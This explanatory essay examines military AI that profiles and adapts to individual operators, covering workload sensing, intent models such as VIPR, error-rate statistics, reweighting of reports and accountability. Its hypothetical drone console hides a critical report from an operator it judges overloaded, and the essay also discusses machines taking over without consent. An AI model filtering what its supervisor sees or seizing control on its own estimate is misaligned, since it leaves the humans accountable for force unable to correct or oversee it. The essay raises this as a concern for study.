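# Accountability for military AI that adapts to individual operators

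## What is an operator-adaptive system in combat?

An operator-adaptive system is a machine that changes its behaviour according to information about the individual using it. Most military equipment, such as a rifle sight, works the same way for a tired recruit as for a rested marksman. An operator-adaptive system uses an operator profile, a stored or live estimate of one person's habits, skills, error rates or mental state. If the profile records a weakness, the system can change its behaviour to offset it, which is called compensation.

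*Toward a Characterization of Adaptive Systems* (Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes, 2012) describes a simple case, a message-handling system for soldiers called the Communications Scheduler. When it sensed that a soldier was under heavy workload, it took over the sorting of incoming messages and changed their order. It also stopped sending messages as they came in, so the soldier had to call them up when there was time.

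Operator-adaptive systems follow a common cycle. Sensors and data feeds supply information about the user, the task and the surroundings. Software turns this into an assessment, for instance by sorting physiological signals into levels of workload. A component that Feigh and her co-authors call the adaptations manager then selects a change in the machine's behaviour, and later has to withdraw it. Researchers have studied when an adaptation should start more than when it should stop, although aircraft have crashed because an autopilot disengaged unexpectedly.

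### People and machines in one team

A human-machine team consists of people and at least one partly autonomous machine, each doing part of a shared task. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models* reports Ben Shneiderman's objection to the word "team". He argues that calling software a teammate will mislead users about what it can do, and he prefers terms such as "supertools", which make it plain that the machine serves a person's goals. The National Academies committee kept the word because an AI system can have a role of its own to perform, whereas a helmet or a map cannot, even if a soldier depends heavily on it. The committee added that being part of a team does not make the machine a person's equal in responsibility or authority.

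Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming*, distinguish teaming from the use of a conventional weapon by the feedback between operator and machine. A gunner can predict what an artillery piece will do, but an uncrewed aircraft that classifies targets by itself gives the operator new information, which may change the operator's next decision. The operator's orders in turn limit what the aircraft does. This feedback can occur even if the machine has no information about who its operator is, so teaming alone does not make a system operator-adaptive.

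Teams also differ in how much of the decision to use force stays with the person. In decision support, software sorts information or recommends actions, and a person formally decides. *Battlefield Applications for Human-Machine Teaming* (Nurkin and Siegel, 2023) cites the example of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that detects, tags and traces objects or people of interest in imagery and other intelligence. Analysts use the results to choose where to look first.

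Under supervised autonomy, the machine can find and attack targets while a person watches and can intervene. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones this way, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. In a 2023 interview, however, the company's chief executive said that the operator makes the final call on every engagement. The same drone can fall into a different category if its users let it do less than it is capable of.

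Full delegation means the machine selects and attacks targets after launch with no further human intervention. The V2U, which Russia deployed in February 2025, is a loitering munition, a drone that searches an area and destroys itself when it strikes a target. Ukrainian intelligence called it autonomous, and it can reportedly search for, select and attack targets without radio contact. Full delegation is older than current AI; Israel's Harpy drone was hunting enemy radars in the early 1990s.

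American policy classifies weapons in a similar way. The Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) distinguishes semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the directive's definitions are based mainly on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets. The wording may change. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive.

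Neither Project Maven nor any of the three weapons (the Altius, the V2U and the Harpy) is known to adapt to its individual operator. The American categories are based on how far a weapon can act without the operator, not on what information it holds about the operator, so two drones could fall into the same category even if only one of them profiled its operator. Adaptation to the operator matters most in decision support and supervised autonomy, because once a person has fully delegated an attack, nobody is left at the controls for the machine to adapt to.

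### Three things called adaptation

Writers on military AI use "adaptation" for at least three different processes, and only two of them concern the operator.

One kind of adaptation is learning about the battlefield. Pfaff (2026) argues in *From Reliability to Fit* that the US Army should judge its AI-enabled command systems by whether people and software together can update their understanding of a changing environment, and not only by whether the software is accurate. A system could become very good at adapting to the enemy and the situation in this way and still hold no information about the officer reading its output.

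A second process is tracking the operator's momentary state, such as overload, fatigue or stress. The system may use physiological evidence, including heart signals, eye movements and electroencephalograms (recordings of the brain's electrical activity from sensors on the scalp). It may also use behavioural evidence, such as when an operator's performance on a task starts to decline. The Communications Scheduler uses this process.

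The third is learning a person's lasting habits and weaknesses. A tank gunner might consistently fix on the first target that appears, or a drone operator might consistently be slow to notice warnings at the edge of the screen. Researchers have studied such stable differences, though much of the work comes from outside combat. *Calibrating Adaptable Automation to Individuals* (Thropp, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2018) examined how differences in attentional control, the capacity to direct and hold one's attention, affect the level of automation that people prefer. Computer tutors that change their teaching as a student's knowledge grows are a similar civilian technology.

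Momentary estimates of an operator's state are harder to separate from lasting records about the operator in practice than in theory. Feigh and colleagues note that methods for estimating mental state from brain signals need constant retuning for each individual. A machine that reads stress from a soldier's brain may therefore already need a record of what is normal for that soldier. The difference still matters to the operator, because an estimate that a sergeant is overloaded goes out of date within minutes, while a record that the same sergeant misjudges distances at dusk can last for years, and other people may want to see it. Sternstein (2026), in *AI-powered military neurotech*, reports that some scientists worry that AI's ability to monitor a soldier's mental state may outpace the means of protecting the data from misuse.

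Systems also differ in who changes the level of automation. In *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation*, a literature review from a US Army laboratory, Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024) use the example of a pilot. Static automation works at a fixed level, so the pilot can only switch the autopilot on or off. Adaptable automation lets the pilot raise or lower the amount of help. Adaptive automation changes the amount by itself, taking on more work when it detects that the pilot is overloaded and handing some back in quiet periods to keep the pilot engaged.

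Adaptable automation makes it clear who chose the level of help, but choosing it adds a task for a pilot who may already have too many. Adaptive automation removes that task but may provide the wrong help. Feigh and colleagues imagine a pilot with a failed engine whose system offers routine weather updates instead of nearby places to land. In an intermediate design, the machine proposes a change and waits for the operator to approve it. Drawing on work published in 1985, Feigh and colleagues call this executive logic and contrast it with emergency logic, under which the machine makes the change without the operator's consent. Designers are most tempted to use emergency logic when the operator has the least time to object.

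### Why armed forces want a machine that fits the person

Workload is the oldest reason for adapting a system to its operator. Aviation researchers wrote in the 1950s that flying an aircraft could demand more mental effort than a person can give, and the demands have grown since. *As fighter pilots prepare to command drone wingmen* (Sampson, 2026) describes new helmet displays from the British company BAE Systems, intended to let fighter pilots serve as one-person command centres. The helmet is evidence of the workload that planners expect, not of adaptation to the pilot.

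The case for adaptive automation, rather than simply more automation, depends on the fact that too little work is dangerous as well as too much. Vogl and colleagues explain that boredom and monotony can cause stress and lower performance. The amount of help that suits a pilot in the middle of an engagement may leave the same pilot inattentive on the flight home, so no fixed setting is right throughout. Civilian research offers some support for adaptive automation. *Teaming with Technology*, which pools studies with industry in mind, found that it reliably reduced operators' workload and moderately improved performance and safety. It also found that badly timed or unexplained switching could erode trust and make it harder for people to keep their skills. It would be rash to assume that the benefits would be as large in combat, where, unlike in a factory, an enemy is trying to confuse the sensors.

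Speed is a related motive, because some emergencies develop faster than a person can diagnose them, let alone adjust an assistant's settings. Edwards Air Force Base reports that Stanford engineers and the US Air Force Test Pilot School evaluated an AI copilot meant to help pilots identify and respond to faults sooner. Such a copilot does not have to profile the pilot. The argument for profiling is that fast help is of little use if the pilot cannot absorb it, and how much a pilot can absorb varies with the person and the moment. Vogl and colleagues go further and suggest that automation that can quickly step in when a pilot is incapacitated or otherwise compromised would probably save lives and aircraft.

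Soldiers who have passed the same course also differ in how well they do each part of the job, and in war they may have to do jobs for which they had little training. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, has funded assistants that watch a person carry out a physical task, give step-by-step guidance and warn of mistakes. The stated aim, according to Space Daily's *Developing Virtual Partners to Assist Military Personnel*, is to widen people's skills as well as reduce their errors. In the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's *AI Copilots Set to Engage the Future of Air Combat* (2024), a developer of VIPR, an experimental AI copilot that tracks its pilot's intentions, says that as a non-pilot he lasts perhaps eight seconds alone in a simulated fight but wins with VIPR's help. This is one developer's anecdote from a simulator, and it doesn't show how much he contributed to the wins, but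 it does show why such systems are attractive.

### Who answers for the team's errors

People can trust such a machine too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what the machine does not flag. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is at least as good as a person's. Improving the machine does not necessarily correct automation bias. Pfaff takes up an argument by John Zerilli and co-authors that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people have little reason to keep checking a machine that seldom fails.

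If an error gets through and someone dies, people who ask who is responsible may be asking about accountability, moral responsibility or legal liability. Accountability means having to explain an action to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. Moral responsibility means deserving blame or credit, which usually depends on what a person knew and could control. Legal liability means that the law allows a court to punish a person or organisation, or order them to pay compensation.

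A hypothetical case in the Just Security article shows how an attack can differ from the one a commander approved. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a formation of enemy tanks that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The drones search for individual tanks and attack in a way that violates the law of armed conflict. The article leaves unclear whether the commander who approved the original target could be held criminally liable under command responsibility, which covers a commander's failure to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes.

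Suppose a general summons the commander to explain the attack and can remove the commander from post. The commander is then accountable, whatever the explanation is. If the reconnaissance was sound and nobody had warned that the drones would go on to hunt single vehicles, the commander may deserve little moral blame. A staff officer who had seen the drones do this in an exercise and said nothing may deserve a lot of blame, even if no inquiry ever calls that officer to give evidence. A court might convict neither, because criminal law has its own requirements about conduct and knowledge.

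Nothing in that case depended on who the operator was. Suppose instead that the brigade's drone operator has a console that tracks the operator's workload and, like the Communications Scheduler, holds messages back when workload is high. A report comes in that the tanks have scattered. The software estimates that the operator is overloaded, classes the report as routine and keeps it off the screen, and the operator lets the attack continue.

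This arrangement does not fit the ordinary understanding of a copilot. In *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* (2023), a Microsoft paper on design, the pilot oversees the copilot, assigns and removes its duties, and has ultimate responsibility for the flight. The National Academies likewise report general agreement that a human should be in charge of a human-AI team, partly because humans are legally and morally responsible for their actions. Demands for meaningful human control rely on the same order of authority, in which the person checks the machine. They require people to understand, direct and be able to stop a weapon well enough to answer for its effects.

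An operator-adaptive machine also assesses its operator and acts on that assessment. Feigh and colleagues compare the ideal adaptive system to a skilled assistant who unobtrusively observes a supervisor's actions and state of mind. At the drone console, the machine under supervision therefore helps determine what its supervisor sees. The software's estimate may have been correct, and an overloaded operator might have missed the report even if it had appeared. But an operator who never learned that the report existed could not correct the estimate, and cannot explain afterwards why the attack went ahead.

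## How does a machine learn one soldier's habits and weaknesses?

The drone console that kept a report off its operator's screen acted on an estimate of workload. To make such an estimate, a system collects signals from the operator, infers a passing state or a lasting trait, stores the result and revises it as more signals come in. Mistakes carry over from one step to the next. If an operator's heart is still racing from a run to the vehicle and the console classifies this as mental strain, it stores a false record of how the operator copes with pressure and compares later readings with that record.

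The inference step needs examples with known answers. Researchers usually put volunteers in a simulator, record their signals and get the answers from a questionnaire or by stopping the task to quiz them about what is going on. The quizzes measure situation awareness, which means perceiving what is nearby, understanding it and projecting what will happen next. Software then learns which signals go with which answers. Since nobody can observe a mental state directly, the software can at best reproduce the results of the questionnaire or quiz.

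### What each signal can reveal

Steering, throttle and button presses can be recorded without extra sensors, and they reveal much about what a person is trying to do. In *Inferring intent from behavior* (Fitch and Kvam, 2023), people steered a ship on a screen with one of five goals, such as ramming another ship or herding it to a location. Neural networks predicted the goal from the steering more accurately overall than human observers did, though the task was easier because the experimenters had fixed the list of goals in advance. In *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a software copilot assisted a simulated pilot with delayed reactions. The copilot helped much more when it inferred the intended landing site, provided that its built-in model of how pilots steer was roughly right. Such a model may not fit a soldier who flies in an unusual way.

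Eye trackers record where an operator looks, which can differ from what the operator notices. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Fight's On!* (2025) describes an experiment on tiredness in long visual searches, in which people more often looked at the target without identifying it as time went on. Someone relying on gaze records alone would count those targets as seen. The driving-simulator experiment in *An Eye Fixation Related Electroencephalography Technique* addressed this problem by pairing each glance with the brain's response to it. The researchers recorded 30 people's brain activity just after they looked at an important object, tested whether they knew about the object, and built a model from the brain regions that distinguished when they knew from when they didn't.

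Voice is convenient to monitor because many operators talk as part of the job. In *Building Trustworthy Cognitive Monitoring for Safety-Critical Human Tasks*, Grzeszczuk, Pochwatko and colleagues (2025) describe a simulator they built to study early signs of fatigue in air traffic controllers' voices. They write that such a system has to cope with the narrow bandwidth and interference of aviation radio, and with controllers' different accents and prescribed vocabulary. Because of that vocabulary, a controller's choice of words probably reveals little about fatigue.

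Heart rate, breathing and the skin's electrical conductance change with mental strain, but they also change with physical effort, which is a serious problem for infantry. *WAUC* recorded people doing mental tasks while physically active. Its heart and breathing measures yielded only two data points per person in each session, too few to test whether a model built on some people would work on others.

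Even a clear signal can have more than one cause. *Operator-agnostic and real-time usable psychophysiological models of trust, workload, and situation awareness* (2025) points out that an operator who keeps accepting a machine's suggestions may trust the machine or may be too busy to check it. The study therefore estimated trust, workload and situation awareness separately for ten volunteers who monitored a simulated spacecraft habitat. It also took a baseline before every trial by having the volunteers sit still and stare at a cross on the screen for 20 seconds, which soldiers under fire cannot do.

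Brain activity seems to be the most informative bodily signal. *Multimodal approach to situation awareness classification using physiological sensors* compared six kinds of sensor on 31 people doing simulated tasks, and electroencephalograms contributed most to classifying situation awareness, followed by eye tracking. The combined model was not clearly better than a rule that always gave the same answer at classifying projection, which is awareness of what will happen next and the part of situation awareness that a pilot about to come under attack needs most.

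None of these signals shows whether a soldier's decisions are right. To judge that, a system needs past decisions scored against the truth, and simulators supply them easily. The Air Force Research Laboratory links F-22 and F-16 simulators for joint missions, logs the pilots' performance automatically and surveys them about workload and stress. It wants to use such data to find patterns in what pilots need to practise. Combat provides far fewer scored decisions. An operator who dismisses a truck as harmless may never learn that it carried a missile launcher, in which case the mistake is not recorded.

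### How VIPR follows a pilot's intentions

The VIPR copilot is designed to estimate what a pilot knows and intends, which is harder than measuring strain. John Winder, who co-leads the project at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, says that fighter pilots need confidence but that it can lead to tunnel vision in combat. VIPR therefore combines a model of the enemy with a model of its own pilot. The enemy model is a graph neural network, which represents aircraft as linked points and predicts their manoeuvres. The pilot model continually updates its estimate of the pilot's intentions and understanding. When the pilot has missed something critical, VIPR warns them, and it can also take over the flying.

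The model of the pilot is a recurrent conditional variational autoencoder (RCVAE). Mannering, Ford and colleagues, including Winder, explain the design in *Generative Artificial Intelligence for Behavioral Intent Prediction* (2024) and test it on a cooperative cooking game.

An autoencoder compresses data into a short list of numbers, then uses the list to reconstruct all or part of the data. In the cooking game, the data are the situation in the kitchen, *x*, and the player's action, *y*, such as moving left. An encoder turns these into 16 numbers, *z*, and a decoder predicts the action from *x* and *z*. The situation alone does not determine the action, because a player standing between the onions and the stove might go either way. The numbers in *z* therefore come to contain information about what the player is trying to do, and Mannering and colleagues interpret them as the player's current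 task.

Training reduces a penalty that, for a single example, looks like this:

*L* = −log *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*) + KL[*q*(*z* | *x*, *y*) ‖ *p*(*z* | *x*)] + *γL*<sub>behaviour</sub>

The first term is large when the decoder gives the player's action a low probability. The KL term measures the gap between two estimates of *z*, one that uses the action and one that uses only the situation. Closing that gap allows the model to estimate the task before the player acts, when a copilot would need the estimate. The last term ties half of the 16 numbers to eight events that people can name, such as picking up an onion, and *γ* sets the weight of this term. Recurrent layers carry information forward from earlier moments, so the estimate draws on a sequence of moves.

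Once trained, the software compares the numbers for the present moment with clusters from earlier play. If they fall in a cluster of moments when players picked up onions, it predicts that this player is about to pick one up.

Mannering and colleagues used recordings of one player from each of 39 pairs and held back 2,000 of the 15,410 time steps for testing. The RCVAE's median accuracy was 0.49 on a measure that penalises clusters for mixing different events. A standard network for sequences scored 0.34 and changed its predictions much more often before the event. The RCVAE's score is better but still modest for a game with six moves and eight events. The model put about half of the events it sorted into one cluster that mixed five different kinds.

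The labels are a bigger worry for anyone who wants to apply this to pilots. The researchers assumed that every move leading up to an event was part of a plan to bring it about. A player who set off for the onions, then changed their mind and fetched a dish, would be labelled as having wanted the dish all along. Mannering and colleagues acknowledge that this labelling may be harder to apply in more complex scenarios. They also trained the model on all the players together, so it describes how people tend to play rather than one person's habits.

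The test covered intentions but not beliefs. A related design in *HiVAE* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) predicted people's routes around a campus map of 3,185 points substantially better than existing methods, but its hidden variables were not grounded in anyone's actual mental state. A model can correctly predict that a pilot will turn left and still misrepresent what the pilot believes is on the right.

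The laboratory describes only in outline how VIPR detects that a pilot has missed something. Suppose a pilot is attacking one enemy aircraft while a second turns in behind. The model of the enemy predicts that the second aircraft will soon be able to fire. A pilot who knew this would probably break off, but this pilot's inputs still fit an attack on the first aircraft, which suggests that the pilot has not noticed the second.

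*Reasoning About Safety-Critical Information Flow Between Pilot and Computer* (2018) sets out a similar inference in formal logic, using the example of Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. It assumes that a minimally rational pilot who knows a safety-critical fact will not take an action that the fact makes unsafe. If the pilot does, the computer infers that the pilot does not know the fact, and it dims or removes less important information until the pilot's inputs change. The inference is wrong if the pilot has seen the danger and accepted the risk. It is also wrong if the computer's data are bad, and on flight 447 ice had blocked the airspeed sensors.

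The laboratory's account dates from 2024, when VIPR ran in an interactive simulation and the team was preparing a more formal evaluation with human pilots. No results of that evaluation appear to be public. The emergency copilot that the US Air Force Test Pilot School has since flown is a different system. Stanford University (2026) compares it to a highly advanced search command that finds information quickly, and does not mention a model of the pilot.

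### What three false alarms in ten can prove

A system may have too few scored decisions from one person to estimate their lasting traits precisely. Suppose a drone operator reviews ten images that contain no threat and reports a threat in three of them. The estimated false-alarm rate is 30%. If the images are independent and the operator's underlying rate is constant, the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. Three or more false alarms in ten would be unlikely if the true rate were 7%, as would three or fewer if it were 65%. These ten images therefore cannot distinguish a careful operator from one who reports threats in most threat-free images. With 30 false alarms in 100 images, the interval narrows to between 21% and 40%.

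The problem gets worse when software searches a whole unit for weak operators. If 100 operators all have an underlying false-alarm rate of 10%, about seven of them will raise three or more false alarms in their first ten images by chance alone. A system that flagged everyone at 30% or above would wrongly identify those seven as weak.

A common remedy is to start each new profile from the group's average and let the individual's own results shift it gradually. The designer might treat the 10% average as if it were 20 earlier images with two false alarms. Adding the operator's three false alarms in ten images makes five in 30, or about 17%. This protects the seven operators who were merely unlucky, but it also makes the system slower to identify an operator who really is wrong 30% of the time. For the first weeks, the profile is based mostly on other people's results.

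People improve with practice, so the system should give old results less weight when it updates its estimate. But if it keeps only the latest 20 images, the estimate stays imprecise however many years the operator has served. Six false alarms among 20 images, for example, give an interval from 12% to 54%. The images may not be independent either. If ten of them come from the end of one sleepless night, those results reflect the operator's fatigue more than their usual performance.

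### New operators, other days and unusual styles

A system that reads bodily signals also starts with too little data about a new person, because people's bodies differ so much. Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025), in *Generalizing Predictive Models of Situation Awareness to Unseen Participants*, estimated the awareness of 31 people during a complex task. When they left a person out of the training data, the errors in estimating that person's awareness grew by 33% to 39%. Background information about the person reversed some of that increase. In *Facial Movement Dynamics Reveal Workload During Complex Multitasking* (2026), a study of 72 people, facial movements revealed workload within individuals but did not transfer reliably to others. The best accuracy on new people was 52.9%, even with data on their task performance.

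The ten-person spacecraft study was more encouraging. For people who were not in its training data, the model scored 0.74 on awareness and 0.46 on workload, on a scale where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is about as good as always guessing the average. However, the volunteers rated their own awareness, whereas Smith and colleagues used objective tests. People who miss something generally do not know they missed it, so the less encouraging result from Smith and colleagues is the better guide for a system meant to catch missed threats.

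A few questions can help a machine learn about a soldier who is new to it. When the Air Force Research Laboratory simulated a 24-hour mission for C-17 transport pilots, the pilots' reports of how much they usually sleep and how much they need helped researchers model how badly lost sleep would affect them.

Signals also change from day to day, even for an operator whose patterns a machine has learned well. In *Incorporation of Multiple-Days Information to Improve the Generalization of EEG-Based Emotion Recognition*, software sorted brain signals into positive, neutral and negative emotions with more than 98% accuracy when the training and test data came from the same day, but accuracy fell to about 60% when they came from different days. *EEG-Driven Decoding Framework for Passenger Hazard Perception in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2026) compared several newer models for recognising from brain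 signals that a passenger perceives danger, and all of them did worse on a session from another day.

A model can learn to rely on the wrong signals. According to *Artificial Neural Network classification of operator workload*, eye blinks or muscle tone that mark one recording session may be absent from the next. Published accuracy figures often don't reflect this problem. *Mental Workload Estimation Based on Physiological Features for Pilot-UAV Teaming Applications* explains that most researchers pool all their recordings and pick test samples at random, so the model is tested on data from the same period it learned from. Accuracy measured this way usually exceeds 80%, but a soldier's commander should not expect the same accuracy the day after calibration. Some simulator trials have used brain signals to control how much help a person gets, so changes in those signals between sessions would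 directly affect the machine's behaviour.

A system can check whether an operator's current signals resemble those it learned from. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) trained several such checks on one person's brain signals and tested them on signals from eight others. Only one method clearly separated the original person from everyone else. With the other methods, a console might keep applying one soldier's profile after another soldier took over.

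More monitoring in peacetime will not provide the missing data on rare events. FlightGlobal reports that researchers tested the Test Pilot School's copilot on cascading failures only in a simulator, because such failures were too dangerous to attempt in flight. A soldier's profile may likewise contain thousands of scored decisions from exercises and none from an ambush at night with the radio jammed. The system then has to treat habits from the exercise range as if they carry over, with no data to check whether they do.

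A statistically sound profile can also present a difference in style as a weakness. One operator might report nine in ten real threats and raise false alarms on three in ten harmless objects, while a second reports seven in ten threats and raises false alarms on one in ten harmless objects. By the measures of signal detection theory, the standard psychological method for such comparisons, the two are equally good at telling threats from harmless objects (the sensitivity index, *d′*, is 1.8 for both), but the first reports on weaker evidence. A profile that records only false alarms would mark the first operator as weaker, although a unit that fears a surprise attack might prefer to have that operator on watch.

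### Privacy, gaming and theft

Monitoring can change how operators behave. If the first operator in the same example learns that the system counts false alarms, the easy response is to report fewer doubtful objects. This improves the score, so the profile shows progress, but the operator is no better at the job and could now leave three in ten real threats unreported instead of one in ten.

Soldiers have reason to care about their scores. *Operator-agnostic and real-time usable psychophysiological models of trust, workload, and situation awareness* notes that people may resist technology that uses their personal data when their performance affects their careers, and cites construction workers who were reluctant to adopt wearable devices because managers might see the data. Grzeszczuk and colleagues expect operators to fear that constant monitoring will be used to evaluate and remove them.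 Both sources concern civilian work, and a soldier has less freedom to refuse a sensor or resign. A profile built to adjust a soldier's display could also reach a promotion board or, after a fatal error, an investigator.

Asking people to report on themselves would be less intrusive, but people find it hard to keep up. Grzeszczuk and colleagues mention a two-week experiment in a mock lunar base where even the researchers taking part struggled to complete short, regular reports on their condition. Another option is to store less data. The spacecraft study's models needed no background information about the individual, which its researchers describe as a privacy benefit. A unit could also keep profiles on the device and delete them after each deployment. This would protect the soldier from an old record, but the system would have to start again with ten images and an interval from 7% to 65%.

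An enemy who stole a set of profiles would learn which operators tire early and which overlook the edge of the screen, and could time or aim an attack accordingly. The enemy could also use the profiles against the soldiers personally. The Air Force Research Laboratory has a project on protecting airmen from hostile influence, and warns that new AI models generate "weaponized hyper-personalized content" at great speed. A list of a soldier's lapses and stress reactions would help an enemy tailor such content to that soldier.

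A profile may be easy to corrupt because its estimates rest on so few cases. Deleting three false alarms from a record of ten reports lowers an operator's false-alarm rate from 30% to zero. Encryption and a log of every change would make such tampering harder, but they would not stop an enemy from sending cheap decoys past the same operator every night. The operator would report some of them as threats, the system would correctly score those reports as false alarms, and the profile would eventually indicate that the operator's warnings deserve less weight.

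## How does it compensate for a weakness?

A profile that marks an operator's warnings as unreliable has no effect until the system acts on it, for example by giving those warnings less weight. A system can compensate for a weakness in five main ways: changing the display, adding alerts, giving the operator's judgement less weight, reallocating tasks or taking over. Each takes more control from the operator than the one before.

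The order is only rough, because a console that hides one urgent report may do more damage than one that takes over the radio for an hour, even though hiding the report changes only the display.

### From the display to the controls

Changing the display leaves every decision with the operator. If a gunner tends to fix on the first target that appears, the sight could dim that target once the gunner has identified it, so that later ones stand out. Guidance can also vary with the operator's mental state. *AdaptiveCoPilot* (2025) describes a cockpit guidance system that combines readings of the pilot's brain activity with a large language model, the technology behind chatbots.

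Alerts are harder to adapt because they interrupt the operator. If a drone operator is slow to notice warnings at the edge of the screen, the system could also play a tone, using an eye tracker to limit it to warnings the operator has not looked at. This would spare attentive operators needless noise. But a tired operator can look at a target without identifying it, and the system would then suppress the tone.

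With reweighting, software combines the operator's report with other evidence and gives the report more or less weight depending on the operator's record. The operator still sees the same screen and presses the same button, and may have no way of noticing the change.

Compensation is easier to see when a system reallocates tasks. The German Aerospace Center (DLR, 2025) ran a simulator study with 19 commercial pilots on a display that lists pending tasks and shows whether the pilot or an assistance system should do each one. The display can assign tasks automatically, for example according to the pilot's current performance, and pilots can change the assignments by hand. An earlier European project, A-PiMod, left more of the choice to the crew. According to the *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS, the European Union's research database, A-PiMod's software inferred the crew's workload, intentions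 and situation awareness from their behaviour, then proposed a distribution of tasks.

*Workload-adaptive and task-specific support for cockpit crews* (Brand and Schulte, 2021) describes a military version, a software agent built into a simulator that behaves like an extra member of a helicopter crew. The agent identifies the crew's workload and their current and upcoming tasks, then selects among several ways of intervening. It has to identify the tasks as well as the workload because automating navigation does little to relieve a crew overloaded with radio traffic.

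Taking over is the only form of compensation that can help an unconscious pilot. It is also the most harmful form if the system has misjudged the pilot, because a competent person loses control of the aircraft in the middle of a fight. The pilot's next actions might have exposed the mistake, but they no longer affect the aircraft.

### Two operators, one report

With reweighting, identical reports can lead to different recommendations. Suppose that 20% of the vehicles on a road are hostile. Operators A and B each detect 90% of the hostile vehicles, but A wrongly flags 30% of the civilian ones and B only 5%. A machine watching the same road detects 80% of the hostile vehicles and wrongly flags 20% of the civilian ones.

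Operator and machine both flag a vehicle as hostile. If their errors are independent, the odds that they are right come from a multiplication:

odds = (share hostile ÷ share civilian) × (machine's detection rate ÷ its false-alarm rate) × (operator's detection rate ÷ operator's false-alarm rate)

The starting odds that a vehicle is hostile are 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. The machine's report multiplies them by 4, which makes them even. A's report then multiplies them by 3, giving odds of 3 to 1, or a probability of 75%. B's report would instead multiply them by 18, giving a probability of about 95%. In 1,000 vehicles, A and the machine would both flag 144 hostile vehicles and 48 civilian ones. B and the machine would both flag 144 hostile vehicles and only eight civilian ones.

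If the system recommends a strike only when a vehicle is at least 90% likely to be hostile, it will recommend one when B reports a hostile vehicle but not when A does. This protects civilians, since a quarter of the vehicles that A and the machine both flag are civilian. But unless someone explains the weighting to A, A will see only that the machine also flagged the vehicle but didn't recommend a strike.

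The calculation is a simple case of a method for combining human and machine labels that Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, developed and tested on photographs:

*p*(*y* | *h*, *m*) ∝ *p*(*h* | *y*) × *p*(*y* | *m*)

Here *y* is the true label, *h* is the person's label and *m* is the machine's output. The first factor on the right comes from the person's error rates. The second is the machine's probability for each label, corrected for overconfidence. In one example, a person labelled a picture of a bear as a dog, while the machine gave "bear" a corrected probability of 78%. Combining the two lowered that probability to 74%, so "bear" was still the most likely label.

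On two collections of photographs, the combination mislabeled 2.9% and 6.6% of images. People alone mislabeled 4.6% and 10.0%, and the machines alone did slightly worse. However, the "person" in these tests was a composite, because the researchers picked one label at random for each image from those that many online workers supplied. The result supports weighting people's labels by their error rates, but it doesn't show how well the method works with one individual's record.

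Kerrigan and colleagues also found that ten labelled examples can be enough to set up the method. That many may improve average accuracy, but they are a weak basis for a strike threshold. If A's 30% false-alarm rate comes from only ten civilian vehicles, the interval around it is 7% to 65%. The probability that A and the machine are right could then be anywhere from about 93% down to 58%, a range that includes the 90% threshold.

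### When 95% is the wrong number

The profile can be out of date. If B is tired and now wrongly flags 30% of civilian vehicles, as A does, the probability that a vehicle flagged by both B and the machine is military falls to 75%, but the system still reports 95%.

Changes of this kind happen to real experts. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy cases correctly cleared, was 82.7% early in the morning and 71.7% late in the morning, so the false-alarm rate rose from about 17% to 28%.

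The operator's judgment may also not be independent of the machine's. If either operator simply repeats the machine's report, this adds no evidence, and the true probability stays at 50% whatever the operator's profile contains. The system would still report 75% for A and 95% for B. If B repeats the machine's answer on half of the vehicles and judges the other half independently, the true probability is about 64%, still far below the reported 95%.

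Kerrigan and colleagues write that independence is unlikely to hold exactly, although the dependence in their photographs appeared fairly weak. The dependence could be much stronger at a console where the operator sees the machine's label first. Even an operator who never sees the label can make the same errors as the machine, because a good decoy may fool both.

One remedy is to get the operator's judgement before showing the machine's. In the user studies in *Adjust for Trust* (2025), researchers compared each person's initial decision with the machine's recommendation and counted how often people switched. A console could also record the initial decision and use only that in the formula, which would add a few seconds per vehicle. The system could also record how readily each operator copies the machine's recommendation. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time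 Pressure* (2023) found that a person's rate of over-reliance on AI stayed stable throughout the study. Personality measures barely predicted this rate, so a system would have to estimate it from the person's work.

Even with a perfect profile of B, the estimate would be wrong if the share of hostile vehicles on the road changed. If only 5% of the vehicles are hostile instead of 20%, about 79% of joint reports from a rested B and the machine are correct.

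### Letting the likelier judge decide

Reweighting merges two judgements. Learning to defer, which trains a machine to choose case by case whether it or a human expert should decide, gives each case to one judge. The human decides if

*P*(*h* = *y* | *x*) ≥ max<sub>*k*</sub> *P*(*y* = *k* | *x*)

The left side is the chance that the human's answer *h* is correct for case *x*. The right side is the probability of the machine's best answer. Suppose a vehicle is half hidden by trees and the machine gives a 60% probability that it is hostile. The operator decides if they judge 85% of such vehicles correctly, but the machine decides if they judge only 55% correctly.

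A is right about 74% of all vehicles, B about 94% and the machine about 80%. A system that had only these overall averages would leave every vehicle to B and take every vehicle away from A, even though A detects more of the hostile ones than the machine does. This happens because the averages count a missed missile launcher and a wrongly flagged family car as one error each. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) connects deferral to cost-sensitive learning, which lets designers weight errors differently, but somebody then has to decide how many missed launchers are as bad as one wrongly flagged car.

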